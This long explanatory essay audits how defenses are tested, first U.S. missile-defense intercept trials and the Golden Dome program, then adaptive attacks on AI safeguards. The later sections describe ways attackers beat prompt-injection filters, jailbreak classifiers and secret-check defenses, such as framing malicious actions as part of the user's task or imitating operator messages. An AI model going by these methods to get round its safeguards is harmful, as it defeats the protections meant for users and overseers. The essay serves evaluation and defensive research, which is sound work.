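The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) claims 12 successes in 19 attempts, but its table shows only 11 hits. Trimble's *MDA Acknowledges Double-Counting On Intercept Test Fact Sheet* reports that the agency later admitted counting one success twice and corrected the figure. A hit in December 2023 brought the total to 12 hits in 20 attempts. DOT&E lists no further intercept attempt by the homeland system through September 2025.

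| Date | Test | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 1999 | IFT-3 | Hit | Found the balloon first, then the warhead |
| Jan 2000 | IFT-4 | Miss | Infrared sensor's cooling failed |
| Jul 2000 | IFT-5 | Miss | Kill vehicle did not separate from booster |
| Jul 2001 | IFT-6 | Hit | A radar wrongly reported a miss |
| Dec 2001 | IFT-7 | Hit | Repeat of IFT-6 |
| Mar 2002 | IFT-8 | Hit | Two small, dim balloons added |
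| Oct 2002 | IFT-9 | Hit | Apparently similar balloons |
| Dec 2002 | IFT-10 | Miss | Kill vehicle did not separate; night launch |
| Dec 2004 | IFT-13c | Miss | Interceptor did not launch, because of software |
| Feb 2005 | IFT-14 | Miss | Interceptor did not launch; a silo arm stuck |
| Sep 2006 | FTG-02 | Disputed | Glancing blow; no decoys |
| Sep 2007 | FTG-03a | Hit | No decoys |
| Dec 2008 | FTG-05 | Hit | Decoys failed to deploy |
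| Jan 2010 | FTG-06 | Miss | Thruster failed; radar also had problems |
| Dec 2010 | FTG-06a | Miss | Vibration upset the guidance |
| Jul 2013 | FTG-07 | Miss | Kill vehicle did not separate |
| Jun 2014 | FTG-06b | Hit | Confirmed a repair after FTG-06a |
| May 2017 | FTG-15 | Hit | First target of intercontinental range |
| Mar 2019 | FTG-11 | Hit | Two interceptors fired at one target |
| Dec 2023 | FTG-12 | Hit | Intermediate-range target |

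The American Physical Society panel counts 11 successes in 20 tests. The difference appears to come from the test of September 2006, which the agency's director, Lieutenant General Henry Obering, called "a total success" that day. More than five years later J. Michael Gilmore, then head of DOT&E, told Congress that the interceptor had struck the warhead only a glancing blow, which would not have destroyed it. The agency still counts the test as a success, arguing in part that an intercept was not a primary objective. In *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that this might be a reason to leave the test off the list. Such an interceptor is meant to destroy the warhead by hitting it, so a hit that leaves the warhead working is better classed as a failure.

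The agency's record also lists the failed December 2004 test as one in which an intercept was not an objective. Leaving out both tests gives 11 successes in 18. The agency also excludes a May 2007 attempt because the target malfunctioned and no interceptor was launched. That exclusion is fair, since the defense had nothing to shoot at. Depending on these choices, the success rate is 55%, 60% or 61%, so the dispute over scoring matters much less than the one over realism.

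In five of the eight misses that everyone agrees on, the kill vehicle never separated from its booster or the interceptor never left its silo. The other three involved a sensor's cooling system, a thruster and a guidance unit. The agency does not attribute any miss to choosing a decoy instead of the warhead. The system may be good at telling the two apart, but the tests gave it few chances to get this wrong.

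### The May 2017 test

On May 30, 2017, an interceptor launched from California hit an intercontinental-range target for the first time. Vice Admiral Jim Syring, director of the Missile Defense Agency, described the target as "a complex, threat-representative ICBM target" in a statement quoted in Air University's *Defense Department Successfully Intercepts Missile in Test*. He went further at a press conference, calling the test "exactly the scenario we would expect to occur during an operational engagement."

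The Union of Concerned Scientists replied in January 2018 with *May 2017 Missile Defense Test Was Not Held Under Real-World Conditions*. It acknowledged that the target flew faster, higher and farther than any before it, and that the hit showed the upgraded kill vehicle and booster generally worked as intended. But it reported that the operators knew approximately when and where the target would launch, what path it would follow and how it would look to the sensors. The target was a single missile without realistic decoys, and it was slower than one that could reach the continental United States.

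The answers to the audit questions mostly support the critics. The defenders knew a lot beforehand, and the Missile Defense Agency tested its own system. The test excluded conditions such as a salvo of missiles and a convincing decoy. Only the question about failure raises little concern, because nobody disputes that the interceptor destroyed its target. Syring had good grounds for calling the target more representative than earlier ones. The claim that the test was "exactly the scenario" goes much further, and would be true only if an enemy fired one missile along a path the United States had been told to expect.

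The critics also went beyond their evidence. Laura Grego, a co-author of the analysis, said that the system would probably have failed in a realistic scenario. She may be right, but nobody ran such a test, and the May test can't show whether the system would have failed it.

### The case for the program

Defenders of the program have good answers to some of these criticisms. Early tests check the engineering. If engineers change the target, flight path and decoys together and the interceptor misses, they may not be able to tell why. The agency's predecessor said it was repeating the July 2001 test to gain confidence in how the system worked. The agency says each test builds on earlier ones and adds more challenging objectives.

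This is sensible as long as the harder tests come before anyone relies on the system. The 2001 plan was to carry out 24 developmental intercept tests by the end of 2006, before starting operational tests, which check a weapon under realistic conditions. The agency had made 11 attempts by that date, and the system was already in service because President Bush had ordered the Pentagon in December 2002 to begin fielding it by 2004. GAO warned in February 2004 that no component due for deployment that September had been flight-tested in the form to be deployed.

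Safety rules also prevent the agency from launching test interceptors from Fort Greely, Alaska, where most of the operational ones are based, and from rehearsing a whole engagement along a North Korean missile's expected path with the system's operational sensors. The agency has partly worked around these limits. In August 2000, DOT&E made 50 recommendations for better testing, 20 of them about flight tests, and GAO later found the agency acting on most of those 20. The agency was adding five regions of the Pacific for intercepts, along with new launch sites, but expected to have used only one of the five regions by September 2004.

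But safety rules don't explain the easy decoys or the lighting. The American Physical Society panel found that testers had timed every successful intercept so that the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When tests included decoys, engineers made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. GAO also found that the tests planned through September 2007 would not include certain countermeasures that DOT&E considered simple for an enemy. The agency replied that it would use harder targets as the system showed it could tell warheads from decoys.

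Secrecy is also a partial answer to the criticism. In May 2002 the agency announced that it would classify the details of its test targets, so outsiders have since had to rely on hints. Days before the July 2013 test, a GAO official described its target as complex, and the month after the test failed, the agency's director described "a representative ICBM target scene." A critic who assumes that such a test had no decoys, or only useless ones, may be wrong. Publishing how a decoy looked would also help an enemy work out what the kill vehicle can distinguish.

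DOT&E has access to the secret details, though, and publishes a classified assessment as well as a public one. In the public chapter, it still ranks the need for realistic threats in flight and ground tests among its top five challenges. If the secret details had resolved this concern, the office could have dropped it.

The agency can also test far more on the ground than in flight. It connects real equipment to simulated attacks and repeats them under many conditions, which would be unaffordable with missiles. This is the best answer to the complaint that 20 flights cannot cover everything. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that no model could have revealed the sensitivity to vibration that ruined the December 2010 test, because nobody yet knew about it. DOT&E reports that independent experts are accrediting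 the agency's models faster than before, but that significant gaps remain, including the modeling of debris after an intercept.

The test hardware has become much more realistic. The ten tests through 2005 used prototype interceptors launched from Kwajalein, out of range of the early-warning radars that would guide a real intercept. From 2006 the agency launched the production model from California and used one of those radars to track the target. The 2019 test was the first with more than one interceptor. DOT&E approved the plan for the December 2023 test and observed it. The target carried countermeasures, according to The War Zone's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked*, though the agency did not disclose what kind. The target was an intermediate-range missile, so in that respect the test was easier than the one in 2017.

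The tests of March and October 2002 apparently included three balloons as decoys. The 2006 and 2007 tests included no decoys, and in 2008 the decoys failed to deploy. Every attempt against working decoys between then and June 2014 missed. The system therefore went more than 11 years without hitting a warhead that had decoys around it. Its hardware became more realistic during that time, so a claim that the tests are "more realistic" should specify which parts are.

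In December 2024, DOT&E refused to approve the agency's master test plan because the plan lacked resources for future flight tests. The agency has since begun redesigning its program around more frequent testing.

### What a scripted failure shows

Philip Coyle, who headed DOT&E from 1994 to 2001 and later served on the American Physical Society panel, stressed that the system often failed even when the testers had arranged for it to succeed. The panel likewise said that the tests were "designed for success" and that the system failed about as often as it hit.

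This matters because a success in easy conditions is weaker evidence about hard ones than a failure is. The agency blamed the July 2013 miss on a leaking battery, which shut down the flight computer and kept the kill vehicle attached to its booster. A fault like that would defeat the interceptor whether or not the enemy used decoys. But hitting a warhead beside a much brighter balloon doesn't show that the interceptor would hit the warhead if the balloon looked just like it.

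The reasoning is easier to follow with the chance of a hit split into two parts. Let $r$ be the probability that the interceptor and its supporting sensors work, and $d$ the probability that a working interceptor then picks the warhead out from the other objects. For one interceptor,

$$P(\text{hit}) = r \times d.$$

In a scripted test with an obvious warhead, $d$ is close to 1, so the result measures almost only $r$. Twelve hits in 20 would suggest an $r$ of about 0.6. If an enemy's decoys cut $d$ to 0.2, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance of a hit is 12%. If engineers then fix enough faults to raise $r$ to 0.9, scripted tests will hit about nine times in ten, but the chance of a hit in the real attack will still be only 18%. A scripted failure lowers the estimate of $r$, which caps the interceptor's performance against any attack, while a success raises that estimate but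 provides almost no evidence about $d$.

The cap is not permanent. Half of the 20 attempts used prototypes, and engineers have since corrected many of the faults that caused misses. The last four attempts, from June 2014 to December 2023, all hit. These hits are better evidence about the current interceptors than a 2005 failure caused by a stuck silo arm, though how much confidence they support is a statistical question. The 60% figure also doesn't apply to the whole system, because the defense would fire several interceptors at each target.

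A repair may not remove the cause either. Engineers could not reproduce the 2013 battery fault on the ground. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing doubted that the battery was the definitive cause, so the booster may have a wider problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Kinetic Energy Kill for Ballistic Missile Defense* found no conclusive evidence of a learning curve over more than two decades of developmental tests. The later run of hits is a reason to revisit that judgment.

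Accidents sometimes make a test less scripted than planned. In January 2010 the target's rocket motor shed unburned fuel as it finished firing, which made the scene more complicated than the planners had expected, and the large sea-based radar guiding the interceptor shut down. The kill vehicle had reportedly spotted the warhead by then, and it missed because of a thruster fault, so the radar shutdown may not have caused the miss. Even so, unplanned debris had disabled a main sensor, and an enemy could produce something similar on purpose. This test gave more information about how the system handles surprises than any scripted success on record.

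### Golden Dome's first tests

Golden Dome, the planned shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is meant to defend the United States against ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced its "first milestone test." A system using directed energy (lasers and similar weapons) had stopped drones and cruise missiles, and Hegseth said it "dynamically defeated every threat." The Pentagon released few technical details (The Debrief, 2026).

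In August the program's head, General Michael Guetlein, told a conference in Alabama that officials had held two tests, one at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to Aerospace America's *Guetlein Golden Dome has first operational site and completed two tests* (2026), he called one the most complex integrated missile defense test the country had carried out, and said both had shown the planned sensors, weapons and control systems would be effective against current threats. He did not name the equipment. The White Sands test, held in June, may be the one Hegseth described. Guetlein called it only "a fraction" of what the program must do by 2028.

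Guetlein's deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, gave a more modest account later that month. He said in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) that the tests were meant to check software and the links that carry data from sensors to weapons, over larger distances than before. It is sensible to check these first, because Golden Dome has to connect old and new equipment from several services, and an interceptor that gets its data late will miss. But a test of data links can succeed completely without showing whether the defense could tell a warhead from a decoy.

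The space-based part of the program is at an even earlier stage. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that twelve contractors have passed ground tests for interceptors that would orbit the Earth. Those tests involved moving data from sensors to interceptors and running spacecraft engines, though requirements varied by company. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The next milestone requires companies to send an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is much less demanding than hitting a missile that is still accelerating.

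Very little of the audit can be completed from the public record. Officials have not disclosed whether the crews knew in advance when the drones and missiles would arrive, from which direction or in what numbers. In January 2026, Guetlein challenged the Missile Defense Agency to deliver a particular test by the summer, so the program's own leadership decided what it wanted from the test. Nobody has said who chose the targets and their tactics, or whether anyone outside the program helped choose them. DOT&E must review the agency's test plans, but CNN reported in 2025, in a story carried by the Texas television station KVIA, that Hegseth had ordered the gutting of that office.

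It is just as unclear what the tests left out. Hegseth mentioned drones and cruise missiles, but no official has said that either test included a long-range ballistic missile, decoys or jamming. Leaving these out would matter because Golden Dome's first stage, due by 2028, is supposed to handle a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. The Pentagon has also refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office on the design, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the tests covered the parts that most need testing.

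Officials have not published any standard for failure either. "Every threat" could mean five drones or fifty, and Hegseth did not say how close any of them came. Gibson said the program wants "to learn where failure is" so that it can build toward success. That is the right purpose for an early test, but neither Gibson nor Guetlein has said what, if anything, failed.

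## Attacking an AI defense with knowledge of how it works

Outsiders can check an AI defense more easily than a missile defense, because many AI developers publish how their defenses work and some release the code. A researcher can design an attack for a particular defense and compare the result with the developer's figure.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call an attack adaptive if the attacker builds it after the defense is complete, uses knowledge of the defense, and is limited only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defense, testers need a new adaptive attack.

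The attacker usually starts by reading the paper and the code for likely weak points. The rest is a loop, which Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps:

1. Propose one or more attempts.
2. Score each attempt by how close it came to beating the defense.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the approach in light of them, and propose again.

In one of the attack programs, an AI model writes eight attempts at a time, the program runs them against the defended system, and a second model rates each outcome from 1 to 10. Without these ratings, the program couldn't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, and its search would be little better than random guessing. A static evaluation doesn't use the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones.

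### Image defenses from 2017 to 2020

Researchers first learned to carry out these attacks on image classifiers. The attacker changes the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier labels it a dog. To find the change, the attacker picks an objective, a number that measures how well the attack is going, and calculates its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels would improve it most. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

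Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten published methods for detecting such altered images and defeated all ten. Two of the detectors caught about 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know a detector was there. When Carlini and Wagner targeted the classifier and the detector together, they succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more. They also found that attacks using the most obvious objective often made a defense look much stronger than it was.

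The following year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from one leading conference, all of which claimed to resist an attacker with full access. Seven worked by making the gradient, which attackers use to find weak spots, useless without removing the weak spots themselves. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly by approximating the gradient. The developers of one defense had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to average over the defense's random choices, and its accuracy fell to zero.

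They could not refute the claims for the other two defenses, both of which trained the classifier on altered images. With one of these defenses, the classifier still labeled 47% of images correctly under attack, so a thorough attack doesn't always break a defense.

By 2020, nearly every new defense came with an adaptive test by its own developers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested 13 of these defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and got past all of them, mostly with simpler attacks than the developers had used. Some developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Others had designed their attack to optimize an objective that could reach its best value even if the attack failed.

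Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each attack must be designed for a particular defense. That is less true now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and argues that defenses should at least be tested against this kind of automated research.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

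Language models are harder to test than image classifiers. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people attacking image classifiers had to keep their changes small, while someone attacking a chatbot can write anything. Gradients are also less useful for choosing words than for adjusting pixels, and nobody has a precise definition of a harmful answer.

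Many developers responded by testing against fixed collections of known attacks. In April 2025 Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, got past eight defenses against prompt injection, with success rates consistently above 50%. Nasr and colleagues published their larger study that October. Its 12 defenses belong to four families:

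- Prompting defenses add instructions for the model. Spotlighting marks the untrusted material so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimized to prevent harmful answers.
- Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) teach the model to resist by training it on examples of attacks.
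- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are classifiers that block suspicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defenses depend on a check that the attacker doesn't know about. Data Sentinel gives a model a small hidden task along with the untrusted text, and rejects the text if the model fails the task. MELON runs an AI agent a second time without the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes any of the same actions.

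Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The gradient attacker works much as it does on images and needs full access to the model. They found it unreliable for text and used it only on RPO. The reinforcement-learning attacker is an AI model that reads a description of the defense, makes five attempts per session over 32 sessions for each case, and learns from its scores. The search attacker is the program described above, with up to 800 attempts per case. The human attackers were more than 500 people who entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and could watch the agent's actions after each attempt.

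The researchers tested the two jailbreak defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, on HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful help. They tested eight of the ten prompt-injection defenses on AgentDojo, in which an AI agent does simulated office and travel tasks and some of the material it reads contains hidden instructions. They tested the other two, StruQ and Data Sentinel, each on its own benchmark. The table gives the AgentDojo results. Every row uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model except the last, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model.

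| Defense | Static attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |

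The reinforcement-learning attacker beat RPO on 98% of requests and beat Circuit Breakers and StruQ every time. The gradient attacker beat RPO on 96% of requests. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search attacker reached 96%. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues give static rates "as low as 1%" and adaptive rates above 95%. The 1%, however, comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same static attack beat Spotlighting 28% of the time, so the defense did almost nothing for that model even against static attacks.

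The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of defense. With GPT-5 Mini, the search attacker succeeded 75% of the time when there was no defense, 49% against PIGuard and 47% against Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would raise these rates too, but they did not test this.

### Why each family failed

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are designed to keep the model focused on the user's request, on the assumption that an injection works by distracting it. Attackers got around this by presenting the malicious action as a necessary part of the user's task, so focusing on the task could lead the model to carry the action out. The attacks that worked against prompting defenses were the same kind as those that worked against undefended models.

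The trained models had learned to resist the attacks in their training data, but the attackers used different ones. In most cases, the reinforcement-learning attacker made its text look like a message from the system's operator. Earlier work on image classifiers had shown that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the classifier throughout its training did help.

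Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block many real notes. PIGuard held out best, at 71%, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a filter. The researchers also gave the attacker an advantage by showing it the filter's confidence score after each attempt.

Defenses that relied on secret knowledge lost most of their value once the attacker knew the secret. Without any information about MELON, the search attacker beat it 76% of the time on Llama 3.3. When the researchers gave the attacker the paper and details of how MELON worked, it soon found instructions that took effect in only one of the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points, but most attacks succeeded even when the details were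 secret.

### People and programs

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the search program on the 29 combinations of defense, model and task that both had attacked. The program succeeded on 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded on every one.

The comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each combination and the program ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. It's fair to conclude that a large crowd finds weaknesses that one run of a program misses, so a developer who has run only the program can expect people to find more.

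The contest also produced very low success rates per submission. In one challenge with MELON, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without the defense. But competitors beat every challenge in the contest, so a developer could accurately report a 0.4% success rate and a critic could report 100%, depending on whether they counted submissions or challenges.

The share of submissions that succeed also depends heavily on who is trying. In a challenge using Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter in place and 9.3% without it. The filter is very unlikely to have made attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who entered and how often they repeated attacks that worked.

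### JBShield's adaptive test

A developer can run an adaptive test in good faith and still get a misleading result. JBShield is a jailbreak defense that reads a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. It calculates two scores, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both are above their thresholds. The full version also adjusts this activity to steer the model toward a safe answer.

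The developers knew that attackers might adapt. *JBShield* (2025) describes three attacks designed partly to lower the harm score and raise the jailbreak score, using 50 prompts for each model. Their average success rates were 0.4%, 4.0% and 0.4%. The second attack never succeeded on Llama-3-8B.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked the defense again on that model. They used the same general method as the second attack, which adds a string of characters to a harmful request and improves it step by step, but they tried several objectives. The number of successes out of 100 requests is calculated here from their percentages:

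| What the attack tried to reduce | Reported success rate | Successes out of 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak score | 0.0% | 0 |
| The model's tendency to refuse | 6.1% | 6 |
| Both scores equally | 14.2% | 14 |
| The harm score | 50.0% | 47 |
| The harm score and the tendency to refuse | 53.4% | 47 |

These attackers all had full access to the model and the defense, and the same limit of 600 steps per request, but their results range from 0 to 47. JBShield needs both scores to be high, so an attacker only has to lower one. Trying to lower both works less well because a change that reduces one tends to raise the other. A tester who tried only to lower both would have reported 14% and might have thought the defense fairly strong.

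It is unclear why the original test found so little. Derya and Sunar note that the JBShield paper doesn't describe the test's objective in detail and that they could find no public code for it.

The success rates in the last two rows have different denominators. Derya and Sunar divide by the number of requests for which their program produced a finished attack, which was 94 for the harm score alone and 88 for the combined objective. The combined objective therefore looks better, although each attack succeeded on 47 requests. Both attacks broke JBShield, and the combined attack also beat the full version on 27 requests, which they report as 30.7%.

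They then built a replacement, which checks the model's internal activity at three depths and five positions in the text. Their best attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps. This is much better than JBShield's result, but they tested only one model and were attacking their own design. The replacement is weaker against some older attacks. It detected only 58% of prompts from PAIR, a well-known program that rewrites a request until the model complies, while JBShield detected 77%. Someone who knew nothing about the new defense could therefore use PAIR to get past its detector more often than their best attack did, though not every undetected prompt would produce a harmful answer.

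### How success changes with more rounds

Attackers who can try again also learn from their failures, and a test that stops early misses this. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured this learning in 21 scenarios where an AI model does a job while an attacking model tries to make it break a rule, for example by revealing a password. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the defender started each round fresh, as a chatbot does in a new conversation.

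| Defender | Beaten in round 1 | Beaten by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising when the contests ended, so the second column is a lower bound even for these attackers.

The table alone doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything. If each attempt on Gemini had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed $1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 14\%$ of the time, which is close to the reported 16.8%. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison on three scenarios, with 15 attempts each. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that history won none. However, in the experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues, an attacker that never saw the replies still did well. One likely reason is that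 their targets were small models, which are easier to beat by repeated guessing.

Remembering the conversation also helped the defender. In another set of contests, attackers beat a defender without memory 31 times out of 54 and a defender with memory 17 times out of 54. A service can't rely on this memory if an attacker can open a new conversation, unless something else links the new conversation to the old one.

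Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks, which worked 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% of the time against a different one. A static evaluation usually consists of attacks that succeeded against some other system, so they are likely to have a low success rate even against a weak defense.

Different attackers find different holes as well. For each defender, the three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though with three times as many contests. When testers have several attacks, Athalye and colleagues recommend counting a case as lost if any of them succeeds. Let $b_{a,i}$ be 1 if attack $a$ beats the defense on case $i$, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ cases,

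$$\text{best single attack} = \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_i b_{a,i}, \qquad \text{all attacks together} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_a b_{a,i}.$$

If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the cases, the success rate is 50% for either attack alone and 100% for an opponent who can try both.

The overall averages hide large differences between scenarios. When Jain and colleagues repeated the password scenario with more contests, attackers beat Claude 30 times out of 60, GPT-5.4 six times and Gemini three times. In a scenario where attackers forged an approval, they beat Gemini 26 times out of 60, GPT-5.4 once and Claude never. A company mainly worried about leaked passwords would be wrong to choose Claude for its low average.

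Longer attacks don't help with every technique. *APort Vault* (2026) compares single messages with longer conversations in attacks on AI agents that make payments. Forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-message attempts and 112 times in 2,183 conversations. For the other techniques, conversations made little difference. A claim that longer attacks are more dangerous could therefore be based on one technique, so testers should report results for each technique separately.

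### Are these attacks realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers had a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defenses could be broken, not how much computing power it would take. Some developers object that no real attacker has unlimited computing power. Athalye and colleagues had argued in 2018 that testers shouldn't restrict it artificially, since a defense that takes ten seconds to beat is no more robust than one that takes one second.

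The objection applies partly to the reinforcement-learning results. That attacker was a private model without safety training, and the researchers kept training it as it attacked. Few criminals could do the same. The objection applies less to the search attacker. When it succeeded against a defended system, the median number of attempts was between 13 and 110, depending on the defense and the model, and it rarely gained much after 200. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports tests of ten defenses against a search that needs fewer resources. Some still gave protection, especially those that rely on the design of the whole system.

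The contestants produced 123 successful injections against the filters without seeing the filters' confidence scores or even knowing whether a defense was present. Their success weakens a stronger complaint, that the attacker had too much information, such as a filter's confidence score, which a company would not normally show a customer.

Another objection is that a filter can be worth having even if experts can beat it, because most misuse is casual. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks, and Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that several imperfect layers may be secure enough in practice. This is reasonable, but each filter needs its own evidence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the success rate of AgentDojo's ready-made attack from 30% to zero. PromptGuard cut it only to 26% and Model Armor to 28%, so on this test they did little to stop even an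 attacker who copied a published method. PIGuard's developers could fairly claim that it stops copied attacks, if its users can accept so many failed tasks.

Nasr and colleagues also chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defense. This is a fair test of whether each defense works, because a real opponent would choose the same way. It would be unfair in a competition between defenses, and they warn that their numbers are not comparable across defenses. For example, Circuit Breakers' 100% and PIGuard's 71% come from different attackers and different tasks, so they don't show that PIGuard is better.

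Readers may also suspect that researchers pick out the few attacks that work. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) addresses this with an automated attacker. The researchers gave an AI model the list of signals that a filter looked for, and after each failure told it whether the filter had caught the attempt or the attempt had failed to fool the target. The filter then did no better than no defense. On GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded in at least 295 of 300 trials with or without it. The researchers' own defense, which checks records of what the agent did, stopped the attack in all 300 trials. That is encouraging, but the attacker had adapted to the filter, not to this defense.

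### Signs of a weak attack

A reader can often tell from a published evaluation that the attack was too weak to support the claim. These are the signs to look for:

- Attackers with less information do better. Someone with full access can do everything an outsider can, so they should succeed at least as often. The developers of one image defense reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access, but only 67% against images that they had designed to fool a different model. This should have warned them that the full-access attack was faulty. Athalye and colleagues later cut the accuracy to 30%.
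- The attack fails even without limits. An attacker who may change an image completely should always succeed. If the success rate stays below 100%, or if random guessing finds weaknesses that the attack misses, the fault is in the attack.
- The test stopped early. The success rate may still be rising at the last round, as it was for Jain and colleagues, or the budget may be tiny. In *APEX* (2026), one of the three adaptive attacks made a single new attempt per round, for at most four rounds. The search attacker in the study by Nasr and colleagues typically needed at least 13 attempts.
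- The adapted attack is worse than the original. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), reworded attacks never beat the defense, but they also succeeded less often than the original attacks when there was no defense. The rewording had weakened them. The same paper includes two stronger automated attacks, which the defense also mostly stopped, and those are better evidence.
- The developers borrowed the attack from work on another defense, or tried only one objective. If they don't describe the objective or release the code, as with JBShield's test, nobody else can check whether it was a good one.
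- The judge resembles the defense. Many researchers use an AI model to decide whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defense could use the same model to block answers, and would then get a perfect score whatever it let through. *MT-JailBench* (2026) also reports that success rates change substantially from one judge to another. Judges can err in the attacker's favor too, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

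## Measuring how much effort a break takes

Testers who avoid those mistakes nearly always break the safeguard. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that the institute's red team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Five months later, the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Since strong and weak safeguards both get broken, it is more useful to measure how much effort the break took. Testing laboratories rate safes similarly, by how many minutes a safe resists an expert with specified tools.

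### What to count

Testers of AI safeguards have several candidate measures:

- Expert hours are the working time that skilled attackers spend before they succeed. A report has to say whose hours it counts. In the test of Anthropic's newest classifiers, one attacker found a serious hole after 30 hours, but everyone who took part spent 1,736 hours between them.
- Money can mean prizes, wages, or the price of the computing and queries an attack uses. These can differ a lot for the same break.
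- Queries are the messages an attacker sends. A program can send thousands while its owner sleeps, so a large number may represent little human work.
- Flags raised are the times a classifier or monitor marks the attacker's activity as suspicious. They matter because a company can ban an account that collects too many.
- Breadth is the share of forbidden questions that one method gets answered. It isn't a cost, but a cost means little without it, because a single answer is usually much cheaper to get than a full set.

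Attackers can use less of one of these by using more of another. The New York Times described four experts at the Institute who asked a chatbot forbidden questions by hand, were refused, and then used their own program to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. They needed few hours that day but many queries, and neither number includes the time they had spent writing the program.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a refusal rate doesn't measure effort, such as how long an attacker would need to find a request that Astra accepts.

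### Anthropic's first bounty program

Anthropic has published the most detailed effort figures, from two separate trials that people often confuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the earlier one, a bounty program for a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Anthropic told them how the system worked and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top prize of $15,000 was for a single method that would get all ten answered.

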